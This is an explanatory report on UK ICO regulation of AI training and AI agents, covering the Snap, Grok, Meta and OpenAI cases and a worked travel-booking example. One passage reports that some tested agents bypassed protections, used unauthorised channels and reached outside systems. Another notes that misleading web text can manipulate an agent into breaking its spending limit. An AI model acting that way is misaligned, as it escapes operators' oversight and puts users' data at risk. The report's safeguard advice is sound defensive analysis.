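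Snap then wrote a much more thorough assessment, and My AI stayed available throughout the case. In May 2024 the ICO announced that the company now complied, and it closed the case without a final order or a fine.

Critics can fairly say that Snap assessed the risks properly only after launch and paid nothing. But the case took only 11 months, and the ICO published a reasoned decision from which other developers could learn what an adequate risk assessment for a chatbot looks like. The ICO spent longer on the programme with the ten developers, but judging by the trade press, their promises haven't produced an equivalent public document for any one company.

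The Snap case was also easier because the law clearly requires an impact assessment before high-risk processing, and Snap could produce one without changing how its model was trained.

### The Grok investigations

On 3 February 2026 the ICO opened formal investigations into two companies over Grok. Poireault names them as X Internet Unlimited Company, which runs the social network X in Europe from Dublin, and X.AI LLC, which develops the chatbot. The ICO is examining how they used personal data in relation to Grok and the chatbot's potential to generate harmful sexualised images and videos. In the preceding weeks, users had been using Grok to turn ordinary photographs of real women and children into pictures of them undressed or nearly so.

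A photograph of a recognisable woman is personal data. Altering it is therefore a use of her data, which must be fair and have a lawful basis. The ICO is also looking at whether the companies built suitable safeguards into Grok before releasing it.

X had already said in mid-January that it had restricted such edits. Public anger had therefore partly achieved a quick fix, so that wasn't the ICO's main reason for opening an investigation. Unlike supervision, a formal investigation can establish whether the companies broke the law before they fixed the problem, and it can end in a fine. The investigations had been running for eight months and were still open when the ICO announced the ten developers' commitments.

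The case is less relevant to training than one might expect, because it concerns what Grok produced from photographs that users gave it, while Ruth's complaint concerns text that a developer collected years earlier. With its supervision paused, xAI may also have faced fewer questions about training data than Apple, unless the investigators are examining that subject too.

### How Ireland supervises

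Ireland's Data Protection Commission oversees many of the same companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. In its September 2026 report on supervising AI from 2021 to 2025, the commission calls this supervision a "voluntary, engagement-driven model", separate from its formal inquiries. The commission tries to find serious risks before a company launches a product in Europe, when the design is still fairly easy to change.

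The commission reports a significant rise in AI cases over the period, partly because of generative AI. It publishes statistics on these cases by year and type of technology, and on the problems it raised most often in its recommendations. Statistics like these let outsiders see how much supervision a regulator does and what it worries about, without exposing any company's documents. The ICO could publish the same figures with little effort.

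The Irish commission has also backed its supervision with court action. In August 2024 it went to Ireland's High Court over X's use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok. X promised the court that it would stop using posts it had collected between 7 May and 1 August that year. X could have been punished for contempt if it broke that promise, so the commitment was much stronger than any the ICO has announced. The commission opened a formal inquiry into Grok's training in April 2025.

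Ireland's Data Protection Commission handled Meta more cautiously than the ICO did. Meta paused its training plans in both the EU and Britain in June 2024. It resumed them in Britain after three months, with a simpler form for users to object, but didn't start training in the EU until May 2025. The commission used the time to ask the EDPB for a legal opinion on AI models. That opinion gave European regulators a common position on anonymity and legitimate interests, and developers now rely on it. The commission also required Meta to report in October 2025 on whether its safeguards were working.

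The longer delay had a cost too. Meta's European users waited for features, and Meta trained on their posts in the end.

### Italy's fine against OpenAI

Italy is the best example of the opposite approach. At the end of March 2023 its regulator temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. Within a month the company had expanded its privacy notice, added a form through which Europeans could object to training, and introduced an age check. The regulator then lifted the ban.

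The regulator took much longer to fine OpenAI, announcing a €15 million penalty in December 2024. It said the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, had not given people enough information, had failed to report a data breach and had lacked a proper age check. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the relevant period. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it in March 2026.

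The case better supports the view that a fine and an order work differently, though people often cite it as proof that fining AI companies doesn't work. The ban led OpenAI to change its practices in four weeks, including by giving non-users a way to object. The fine came 20 months after the regulator lifted the ban, and OpenAI ultimately didn't have to pay it. The nearest British equivalent to the ban is an urgent enforcement notice, which wouldn't require the ICO to prove that a sum was proportionate.

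But an order that cut off a whole service over a privacy notice would be hard to defend, because millions of people used ChatGPT by 2023 and far more depend on chatbots now. The ICO could instead order something narrower, such as a clear notice and a working objection form by a certain date.

### The case for supervision

The best argument for supervision is that it is faster than enforcement. The ICO fined Clearview AI £7.5 million in May 2022. The Upper Tribunal ruled for the ICO 41 months later, in October 2025, but the ruling settled little more than whether UK law applied, and the case went back to a lower tribunal. A developer that trains a model every eight months would have trained five in that time.

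The ICO can also lose an enforcement case, as it largely did against Experian after three and a half years. Every other data broker could then cite the ruling. A test case on AI training would be at least as uncertain. In May 2025 a German appeal court refused a consumer group's request to stop Meta's AI training, accepting at that preliminary stage that legitimate interests could justify it. A British court might well agree, perhaps on terms more generous to developers than the ICO's current expectations.

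A regulator can also obtain an LIA by issuing an information notice, and a company that knowingly lies in response commits a crime. This weakens another argument made by supporters of supervision, that it gives a regulator access to internal documents. Supervision does give the regulator more explanation, because a company that expects to improve its LIA will probably send drafts, bring engineers to meetings and admit what it doesn't know, while one that expects a fine will send whatever its lawyers approve.

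Supervision may be the only approach likely to achieve much with DeepSeek. A fine is hard to collect from a company with few assets in Britain, and a Chinese court is unlikely to help. These obstacles don't apply to Google, Microsoft or Meta, which have thousands of staff in London.

The Deregulation Act 2015 also requires the ICO to have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth, and the 2025 Act adds innovation and competition. But the government's own guidance on the growth duty says that it doesn't legitimise non-compliance. The duty is only a reason to choose the cheaper of two ways to make Tarnside obey the law.

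### The case against supervision

Supervision ends without a finding that anyone broke the law. If the ICO had formally found that Tarnside trained on Ruth's post unlawfully, she could rely on that in court, though it wouldn't bind the judge. Without that finding, she has to prove the breach herself, and Tarnside and the ICO hold the documents she needs.

She would also have to prove that the breach harmed her. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court rejected a claim against Google on behalf of about 4 million iPhone users, because the claimant hadn't shown what damage each of them had suffered. Few people will sue a developer over one forum post, and they can't easily sue as a group. The ICO's decision is more important because private claims are unlikely to make up for a lack of enforcement.

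Supervision also does little about past training. Apple's promised documents will explain what it does with training data, but they won't change models it has already trained. The ICO could issue an enforcement notice ordering a company to delete data, as it did with Clearview. The EDPB said in 2024 that EU regulators could order a company to erase a dataset or, if necessary, a model. Destroying a £300 million model because of Ruth's post would be absurd, but the ICO could order Tarnside to delete the people-search pages it never needed, test the current model for memorised addresses, and train the next one without those pages.

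The public can't check many of the promises either, and freedom of information requests may not help. KBY Technologies repeats a report by the trade site PPC Land that the ICO withheld its correspondence with Meta about Muse from someone who made such a request, though KBY had not seen the ICO's reply. If the report is right, the ICO may also withhold Apple's LIA.

Supporters of supervision often draw on *Responsive Regulation* (1992), in which Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that regulators should begin with persuasion and use harsher measures on companies that don't respond. Persuasion is cheap and most companies want to comply, so regulators can save expensive cases for the few that don't. But this approach works only if companies believe the regulator will escalate. A developer that has seen the ICO fine companies for poor security, but never for how they trained a model, might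 reasonably conclude that it can delay complying.

The Grok investigations may change that belief, depending on how they end. If the ICO closes them after two years with a reprimand, the other ten developers will learn that even the company it worried about most was treated leniently.

The ICO can supervise a company on some duties and enforce others. Tarnside clearly has to answer Ruth within a month, and Ruth can prove with a few emails that it didn't. An enforcement notice suits a breach like that, and the ICO would be unlikely to lose an appeal. It is much harder to decide whether Tarnside needed 450 million forum pages with personal data, and a year of questions and trial results would probably achieve more there than an order. By sorting whole companies into those it supervises and those it investigates, the ICO risks being too gentle about clear duties.

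### Asking the government to change the law

Supervision is easiest to defend where nobody knows how to comply, which is why the ICO has raised the technical problems of training with the government. Privacy Laws & Business quotes the ICO as saying that a solution needs "ongoing collaboration between industry, regulators and Government".

This is an unusual position for a regulator. The ICO would normally stop a practice that is unlawful, and it has no need to involve ministers if the practice is lawful. It seems to think that some practices fall in between, where a developer can do everything technically possible and still not fully comply. It would be strange to fine a company for failing to do something that no company can do. But the developers chose to train on data they couldn't later remove, and the law required them to consider people's rights before they started.

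The trade press accounts don't include details of the change the ICO wants. Parliament could specify what a developer must do when someone asks for the removal of data from a trained model. For instance, it could accept as sufficient that the developer deletes the data from the training set, tests the current model and excludes the data from the next one. That would replace a broad right that Tarnside can't fully honour with a narrower one that Ruth could use. Ministers could also address the unresolved problem with special category data by adding a condition.

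Industry will probably ask for more than that, such as a general permission to train on public data. This would also remove the legal uncertainty, but it would leave Ruth with much less protection. The ICO's influence on ministers is therefore important, and it would help if the ICO published what it has told them.

Ministers have reason to be cautious. The European Commission decided in December 2025 that UK law still protects personal data well enough for companies to send it from the EU to Britain without extra safeguards. That decision lasts until 2031, but the Commission can withdraw it sooner if British protection falls too far. The EU is considering its own exemption for AI development, which would give Britain more room for a similar one.

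Until Parliament acts, the ICO's tolerance gives developers only limited reassurance, because it doesn't bind the courts. If Ruth sued Tarnside, the company couldn't use as a defence that the ICO had read its LIA and asked only for small changes. A new law also wouldn't normally make earlier training lawful.

### Reception and the ICO's wider record

Trade publications gave the October announcement different headlines. Privacy Laws & Business wrote that the ICO "makes ten leading AI companies change course", which somewhat overstates the result, since its two detailed examples are changes to documents. Poireault wrote more cautiously that the companies had pledged changes. The lawyer Jameson described the regulator as "hailing" the commitments, but his article mostly compares its expectations with the EU's. A lawyer's clients probably need that comparison most, because the expectations apply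 to every developer, not only the ten that made commitments.

KBY Technologies was more critical of the later schemes for Meta and OpenAI, calling the arrangement "lighter than it sounds". It noted that the ICO hadn't said it had checked OpenAI's product and found it compliant. The same caution applies to the ten developers, because promising to improve doesn't show that they already comply.

The most serious criticism of the ICO's approach predates the October 2026 commitments and is not limited to AI. In November 2025 more than 70 organisations, academics and lawyers asked a parliamentary committee to investigate what they called a "collapse in enforcement activity". They were reacting to the ICO's decision not to formally investigate the Ministry of Defence over a leak of the details of nearly 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain, some of whom feared for their lives. The ICO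 replied that it has a range of powers and chooses among them according to the problem.

John Edwards, then the Information Commissioner, had given a fuller defence in an interview with *The Times* a year earlier. He said that he didn't think fines necessarily had the greatest impact, and that fining big technology companies would tie up his office in litigation for years. The Clearview and Experian cases support the second point, but it is an uncomfortable argument because it implies that a company can protect itself from fines by being rich enough to fight them.

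The ICO still fines companies. In 2025 it fined the genetic testing company 23andMe £2.31 million and the outsourcing company Capita £14 million, both for poor security that let hackers take people's data. In 2024 it also ordered Serco Leisure to stop using facial recognition and fingerprints to record staff attendance. In each case the ICO could point to a fairly clear duty and to identifiable people whose data the company had mishandled. Ruth's case against Tarnside lacks both, except where it concerns simpler duties such as answering her email.

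## Applying data protection law to AI agents

A developer collects its training data in advance, so the ICO can at least ask what the data contains. An AI agent also collects personal data while it works, and neither the company running it nor the person using it knows beforehand exactly what it will open.

An agent is usually a language model running in a loop. Software gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser, an email account and a payment service. The model writes a request to use a tool, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. The model then picks its next step.

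Many agents also keep a memory, a set of notes they reread in later sessions, and pass data to outside tools and other companies' agents. Their mistakes have more direct effects than a chatbot's, because an agent that gets someone's flight details wrong may cancel the flight, while a chatbot would only give false information.

### Booking a trip for two

Suppose Ruth wants to spend a week in Lisbon with her friend Amina. She uses an agent run by Fellside, an invented travel company that pays Tarnside for access to its model. She connects her email and calendar, sets a budget of £1,500, and tells the agent that she has multiple sclerosis and needs a step-free hotel.

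Ruth has no duties as a controller, because the UK GDPR exempts what individuals do for purely personal purposes. Fellside is the controller for most of the task, since it decides what the agent is for and what it can access. Tarnside is probably a processor, a company that handles data only on a controller's instructions and has fewer duties. It would become a controller if it kept Ruth's conversation to train its next model.

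| Step | Personal data | Likely controller | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth describes the trip | Name, dates, budget, illness | Fellside | Explain how it uses the data, and get explicit consent for the health data |
| The agent reads her calendar and email | Appointments, and other people's messages | Fellside | Open only what the booking requires |
| It asks hotels' and airlines' agents for offers | Dates, number of travellers, need for step-free access | Fellside | Leave out names until there is something to book |
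| It books and pays | Both women's passport details, Ruth's card number | Fellside, then the airline and hotel for what they receive | Send accurate data securely, and tell Amina |
| The airline's fraud software cancels the ticket | Payment history | The airline | If the effect is significant, tell Ruth and let her contest the decision before a human |
| The agent saves notes for next time | Illness, Amina's name, taste in hotels | Fellside | Correct mistakes and delete the notes when it no longer needs them |

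Reading the calendar is probably the easiest step to get wrong. The agent only needs to check which weeks are free, but it may also see a neurology appointment and what Amina wrote about her divorce. Fellside could request only free and busy times from the calendar service.

Amina never used Fellside, so she is in much the same position as Ruth was when Tarnside copied her gardening post. But Fellside can easily reach her, because the booking includes her contact details. Fellside would struggle to argue that telling Amina takes disproportionate effort when it could add a paragraph to her confirmation email.

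The airline's duty depends on provisions that replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR on 5 February 2026, as Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* explains. The old article banned significant decisions made without human involvement unless one of three exceptions applied. The new rules generally allow such decisions if the organisation tells people about them, lets people contest them and gives people access to a human. CMS's *UK data protection* notes that extra restrictions still apply to decisions involving special category data, so the airline would have less freedom if its software had used information about Ruth's illness. Cancelling a holiday may not be a significant enough decision for these rules to apply, though cancelling a flight to hospital surely would be.

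Responsibility is harder to assign when two companies' agents deal with each other. If the hotel's agent asks for Ruth's diagnosis and Fellside's agent supplies it, Fellside has disclosed too much and the hotel has collected too much, and each can blame the other. The UK government's *Data regulation in the age of AI and other data-intensive technologies* acknowledges that new supply chains may test how the existing rules work in practice.

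### The January 2026 Tech Futures report

The ICO had considered many of these problems in a January 2026 report on agentic AI, part of its Tech Futures series. The report's list of new risks includes unclear responsibility along the supply chain, purposes so broad that they cover any open-ended task, and personal assistants that gather a lot of information about one person in one place. The ICO described a poorly built agent as one that has no clear purpose, is connected to databases it doesn't need, or can't be monitored or stopped.

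The ICO's main argument about responsibility is in *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of the report. The chapter accepts that companies don't fully control what their agents do, but argues that they remain responsible for an agent's use of personal data because they decide whether to deploy it and how much risk to tolerate. The ICO also predicted that agents would not be conscious or have intent within two to five years. The argument doesn't depend on that prediction, since an employer is generally responsible for what its staff do with customers' data even though staff are conscious.

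Companies disagreed most about how much data an agent should have. Some told the ICO that an agent with little access can't do much, and that more context makes it better and more personal. Others wanted users to choose at the start what the agent can open, perhaps adding more once it has proved reliable. The ICO replied that an organisation must not give an agent access to information just because it might be useful later. That rules out connecting Ruth's whole inbox in case it's needed for a future trip, but it doesn't settle how much of her data the agent needs for her current trip.

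The report also warned of "cascading hallucinations", in which an agent invents a fact and passes it on to databases or other agents. Long tasks make this more likely. If each of 20 steps has an independent 1% chance of introducing an error, about 18% of tasks will contain at least one. An error saved in the agent's memory can also affect later tasks. The ICO gave the example of a lettings company whose agent judges a prospective tenant on incorrect information. If the agent drew on many sources and added its own inferences, the tenant may be unable to find out where the error began.

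An agent can also infer special category data without being asked to. It could infer from Ruth's calendar that she may have a neurological illness, even if she had never mentioned one. The ICO told organisations to assess beforehand whether this could happen, and either have an Article 9 condition for such inferences or restrict the agent's ability to make them.

The regulator was hopeful about some uses of agents. In a survey it commissioned, two in five UK adults said they never read cookie policies or settings. The ICO's *Innovation opportunities* suggests that an agent could read them and compare them with its user's preferences. An agent could also help organisations find the data that people request, although someone would have to check that the agent hadn't invented any of it.

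None of this was formal guidance. In *Next steps*, the ICO told readers not to treat the report as an explanation of what the regulator expects, and Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI* (2026) observed that the report didn't offer detailed measures for reducing the risks. The report also described many uses of agents as unproven, which soon looked dated. Biometric Update's *UK ICO launches report, unveils plans to foster responsible agentic AI* cited a survey of large American firms in which the share of chief information officers who refused to give agents meaningful autonomy had already fallen from 98.3% to 63.3% between August and November 2025. Meta launched its Muse assistant in Britain in November 2026.

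### The ICO's enquiries about agents

By October 2026 the ICO had made enquiries about recent tests and deployments of agents with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. According to DIGIT, some agents had reportedly bypassed protections, used unauthorised communication channels and reached outside systems such as Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. Neither DIGIT nor Stan links these incidents to particular organisations among the four.

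The ICO's Richard Nevinson responded that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". This follows from how the law defines a controller. If Fellside's agent emails Ruth's passport to the wrong hotel, Fellside cannot defend itself by saying that nobody at the company told the agent to do it, because Fellside chose to deploy the agent and gave it the passport and the email account.

The security duty requires appropriate measures, not perfect results, so a company whose agent did something no competent engineer would have foreseen may not have broken the law. That argument weakens with each published incident, and after October 2026 a company could hardly claim it had no reason to expect an agent to get around a restriction.

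Data protection law also applies only where personal data is involved. An agent that leaves a test environment and reads a public list of software may have done nothing that concerns the ICO, but one that gets into people's accounts has caused a data breach. The organisation running the test would then be accountable for its safeguards, even if it ran the test to make agents safer.

The ICO doesn't appear to have published any outcome from its enquiries by early December 2026. An enquiry is less formal than an investigation, and the ICO can end an enquiry without making a finding. In November, Meta and OpenAI agreed to report voluntarily on their consumer agents, which may or may not have resulted from the enquiries.

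### The call for evidence

On the day it announced the ten developers' commitments, the ICO published a 37-page call for evidence on agents. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the document divides each of its six themes into the challenge, the ICO's expectations and the evidence it wants. The ICO had declined to state expectations in January, so it had become more confident in nine months.

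The ICO was building partly on work with other regulators. In March 2026 the four members of the DRCF (the ICO and the regulators for competition, financial services and communications) published a paper that described five levels of autonomy. They agreed that existing rules on transparency, fairness and consumer protection applied to agents.

*UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026) counted 30 requests for evidence. The last column below applies each theme to Ruth's trip.

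| Theme | Requests | An example of what the ICO asked for | What Fellside might have to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data security | 5 | Tamper-evident logs that record which agent acted | Which agent sent the passport details |
| Transparency | 8 | Summaries after a task of what an agent did and with whose data | A list for Ruth of every company that received her data |
| Accountability | 5 | What developers should tell deployers so that they can assign legal roles | What Tarnside keeps, and for how long |
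| Automated decisions | 5 | How logs support decisions made in several stages | Why the agent rejected a hotel |
| Fairness and purpose limitation | 3 | Real assessments of whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one | Why it may use trip notes to improve the agent |
| Lawful processing | 4 | How companies assess legitimate interests when training models that direct other agents | Whether its customers' bookings go into training |

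Seven additional questions covered adoption, barriers and benefits, including whether uncertainty about data protection had delayed or stopped a deployment.

Transparency drew the most requests, some of them about individual parts of an interface. The ICO probably has the most to learn about transparency, because it can easily state the duty to inform people but can't design the interfaces that do so. It admitted that "policy alone can't address many of the challenges" and asked for tools and processes as well as legal opinions.

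The call was aimed at developers, deployers and other experts. Amina is unlikely to respond, since she may not know that an agent handled her passport details. The ICO will therefore learn more about what companies find difficult than about what people like her would object to, unless it learns about those objections from campaign groups or its own research.

The call closed on 20 November. No responses appear to have been published by early December, by the ICO or by the companies involved.

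### The November report on advertising

The ICO published *AdTech 3.0* (2026) on 13 November, a week before the call closed. The report examines advertising that uses language models and agents. Its central finding is that these create no new data protection requirements. It also covers the Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations, which restrict how organisations store or read information, such as cookies, on people's devices.

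The report's main additions concern inferences. In January the ICO warned that agents might infer sensitive facts while pursuing a goal. With advertising, an advertiser may also profit from those inferences. If Fellside showed adverts beside the chat, its software might infer from "step-free" that Ruth is disabled and show her adverts for mobility scooters. The ICO expects organisations to know what information enters the system and which inferences affect the choice of advert. It also wants people to be able to recognise advertising, so Ruth should be able to tell if the agent put a hotel first because the hotel paid.

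The ICO expects evidence of suppliers' data sources, purposes and controls, and doesn't regard labels or contractual assurances as enough by themselves. A clause in which Tarnside promises to respect privacy would therefore be weak evidence of what it does with Ruth's chat. The ICO thinks agents could also reduce the number of companies that handle people's data for an advert, depending on how organisations build them.

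### Checks for an organisation deploying an agent

Fellside can test its agent without waiting for further guidance, starting with a list of every tool the agent can use, what it can read or change with each, and when the access ends. Software outside the model should enforce these limits. The ICO lists manipulation of an agent's reasoning as a security threat, and misleading text on a web page might cause a model to ignore an instruction to stay under £1,500. If the payment system rejects anything above £1,500, the agent can't spend more, even if the model has been misled.

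Fellside also has to prevent one customer from obtaining another's data. To test this, it could put an invented passport number in one account and try to obtain it through a second. If 3,000 attempts all fail, the leak rate could still be nearly 1 in 1,000, or about ten leaks a day at 10,000 bookings a day. Fellside should therefore run many more attempts before launch.

A trial can show how much data the agent needs. Suppose it completes 470 of 500 test trips with access to a full inbox, and 468 with access only to free and busy times and the passport details users type in. Fellside then has no good reason to connect the inbox. It should set limits on memory in the same way, perhaps deleting trip notes 30 days after the return flight unless the customer chooses to keep them.

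Human approval works only if people read what they approve. An agent might take 40 actions to book one trip, and a customer asked to approve each one will soon accept them all without looking. Fellside could ask only before the agent spends money, cancels something or sends passport or health details to a new recipient. It could then test the approval screen by showing 200 volunteers a booking with the wrong date. If only 90 notice, the screen is a poor safeguard.

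Staff can also approve things carelessly. In March 2026, an ICO report on automated recruitment found significant compliance gaps. Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon* highlights organisations that claimed to include human review.

Fellside should log which agent acted, when, with which tool, what kind of data it used and who received the data. Software can make the log tamper-evident by adding to each entry a short code calculated from that entry and the code before it. If somebody alters an old entry, the later codes no longer match. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate every code, so Fellside should send the latest one to an outside party each day.

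A log that copied every passport number would itself be a liability. It's usually enough to record that the agent sent "passport details" to a named airline. To check that the log is useful, someone who didn't build the agent could try to work out from it who received each customer's data in 20 finished bookings. Fellside would need the same information to answer an access request from Ruth.

Lastly, Fellside needs a plan for breaches. A controller must report a personal data breach to the ICO within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people affected without undue delay. If Fellside learns at 6 pm on a Friday that its agent has sent 300 passport scans to the wrong hotels, it has until 6 pm on Monday to report the breach, and the agent could send hundreds more before then. Someone on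 duty that weekend must be able to stop the agent, cancel its access to email and payments, find the 300 customers in the log, and ask the hotels to delete the files. Fellside should rehearse this before launch, and Tarnside should take part if it runs the model.

### The statutory code on AI and automated decisions

The answers to the call for evidence will inform the dedicated guidance on agents that the ICO promised ministers in May 2026 and a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making. The 2025 Act gave the government the power to require such a code by adding section 124A to the Data Protection Act 2018. Ministers made the regulations requiring the code on 16 April 2026, and the regulations took effect on 12 May, according to Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force*. Ministers used a procedure under which regulations become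 law without a vote unless Parliament rejects them, as the UK Parliament's *Data Protection Act 2018 (Code of Practice on Artificial Intelligence)* (2026) records.

The code must cover the use of personal data in developing and using AI, so it could address Tarnside's training as well as Fellside's agent. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Act (Code of Practice on Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making)* adds that the ICO must give guidance on children's data. Arnold & Porter stress that the code matters to any organisation subject to the UK GDPR that uses AI to make or support decisions about people, even if it bought the tool from someone else, so Fellside can't leave compliance to Tarnside.

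Under the 2018 Act, failing to follow the code doesn't by itself make anyone liable. But courts and the ICO must take the code into account, so a company that departs from it should be able to explain how it complied with the law in another way. The law firm Burges Salmon expects the code to set "binding" expectations, which is too strong if it suggests that breaking the code is itself unlawful.

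The ICO has not published a date for the code. In February 2026 Slaughter and May's *ICO updates on plans for supporting economic growth* described the timing as unclear, and later announcements haven't narrowed it down. Once the ICO has a final version, ministers must put it before Parliament for 40 days, and it takes effect 21 days after the ICO issues it. Because the evidence on agents won't arrive until late November, the code can't realistically apply before 2027. Companies that deploy agents before the code applies will have to rely on the law itself, the ICO's existing AI guidance and its draft guidance on automated decisions.

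### Personalised and companion chatbots

The ICO has also made the growing personalisation of consumer AI a priority. Poireault reports that this covers popular general-purpose chatbots and ones people use for role-play and companionship. The regulator is conducting research with the public, and in May it promised to help consumers deal with increasingly personalised AI. It doesn't appear to have published findings or specific rules for these products yet.

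A companion chatbot that remembers what users tell it raises some of the same problems as Fellside's agent, even if it never books anything. Over a year of evening conversations, Ruth might tell it about her illness, her loneliness and an argument with Amina. A travel company would need only a fraction of this for a booking, but a companion's developer can say that remembering personal details is the service its users want, which makes it harder to argue that the developer holds too much data. A regulator would do better to ask what else the developer uses the conversations for, such as training and advertising, and whether Ruth can see and delete what the chatbot remembers.

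Consent is also a weaker safeguard here than usual. Ruth might agree to the use of her health data on the first day, before she knows how much she will reveal, and a chatbot designed to seem like a friend encourages her to reveal more. The developer could ask again when conversations turn to health or sex, and could keep the chatbot's memory of those subjects off unless she turns it on. Neither Ruth's consent nor these measures would give Amina a say in what the chatbot remembers about her.

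In 2025 Italy's regulator fined Luka, the American developer of the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million after finding that it had not identified a proper lawful basis for processing personal data and lacked effective age checks. Snap was able to end the ICO's My AI investigation by writing a better risk assessment, but a developer whose product depends on people confiding in it may have to change the product.
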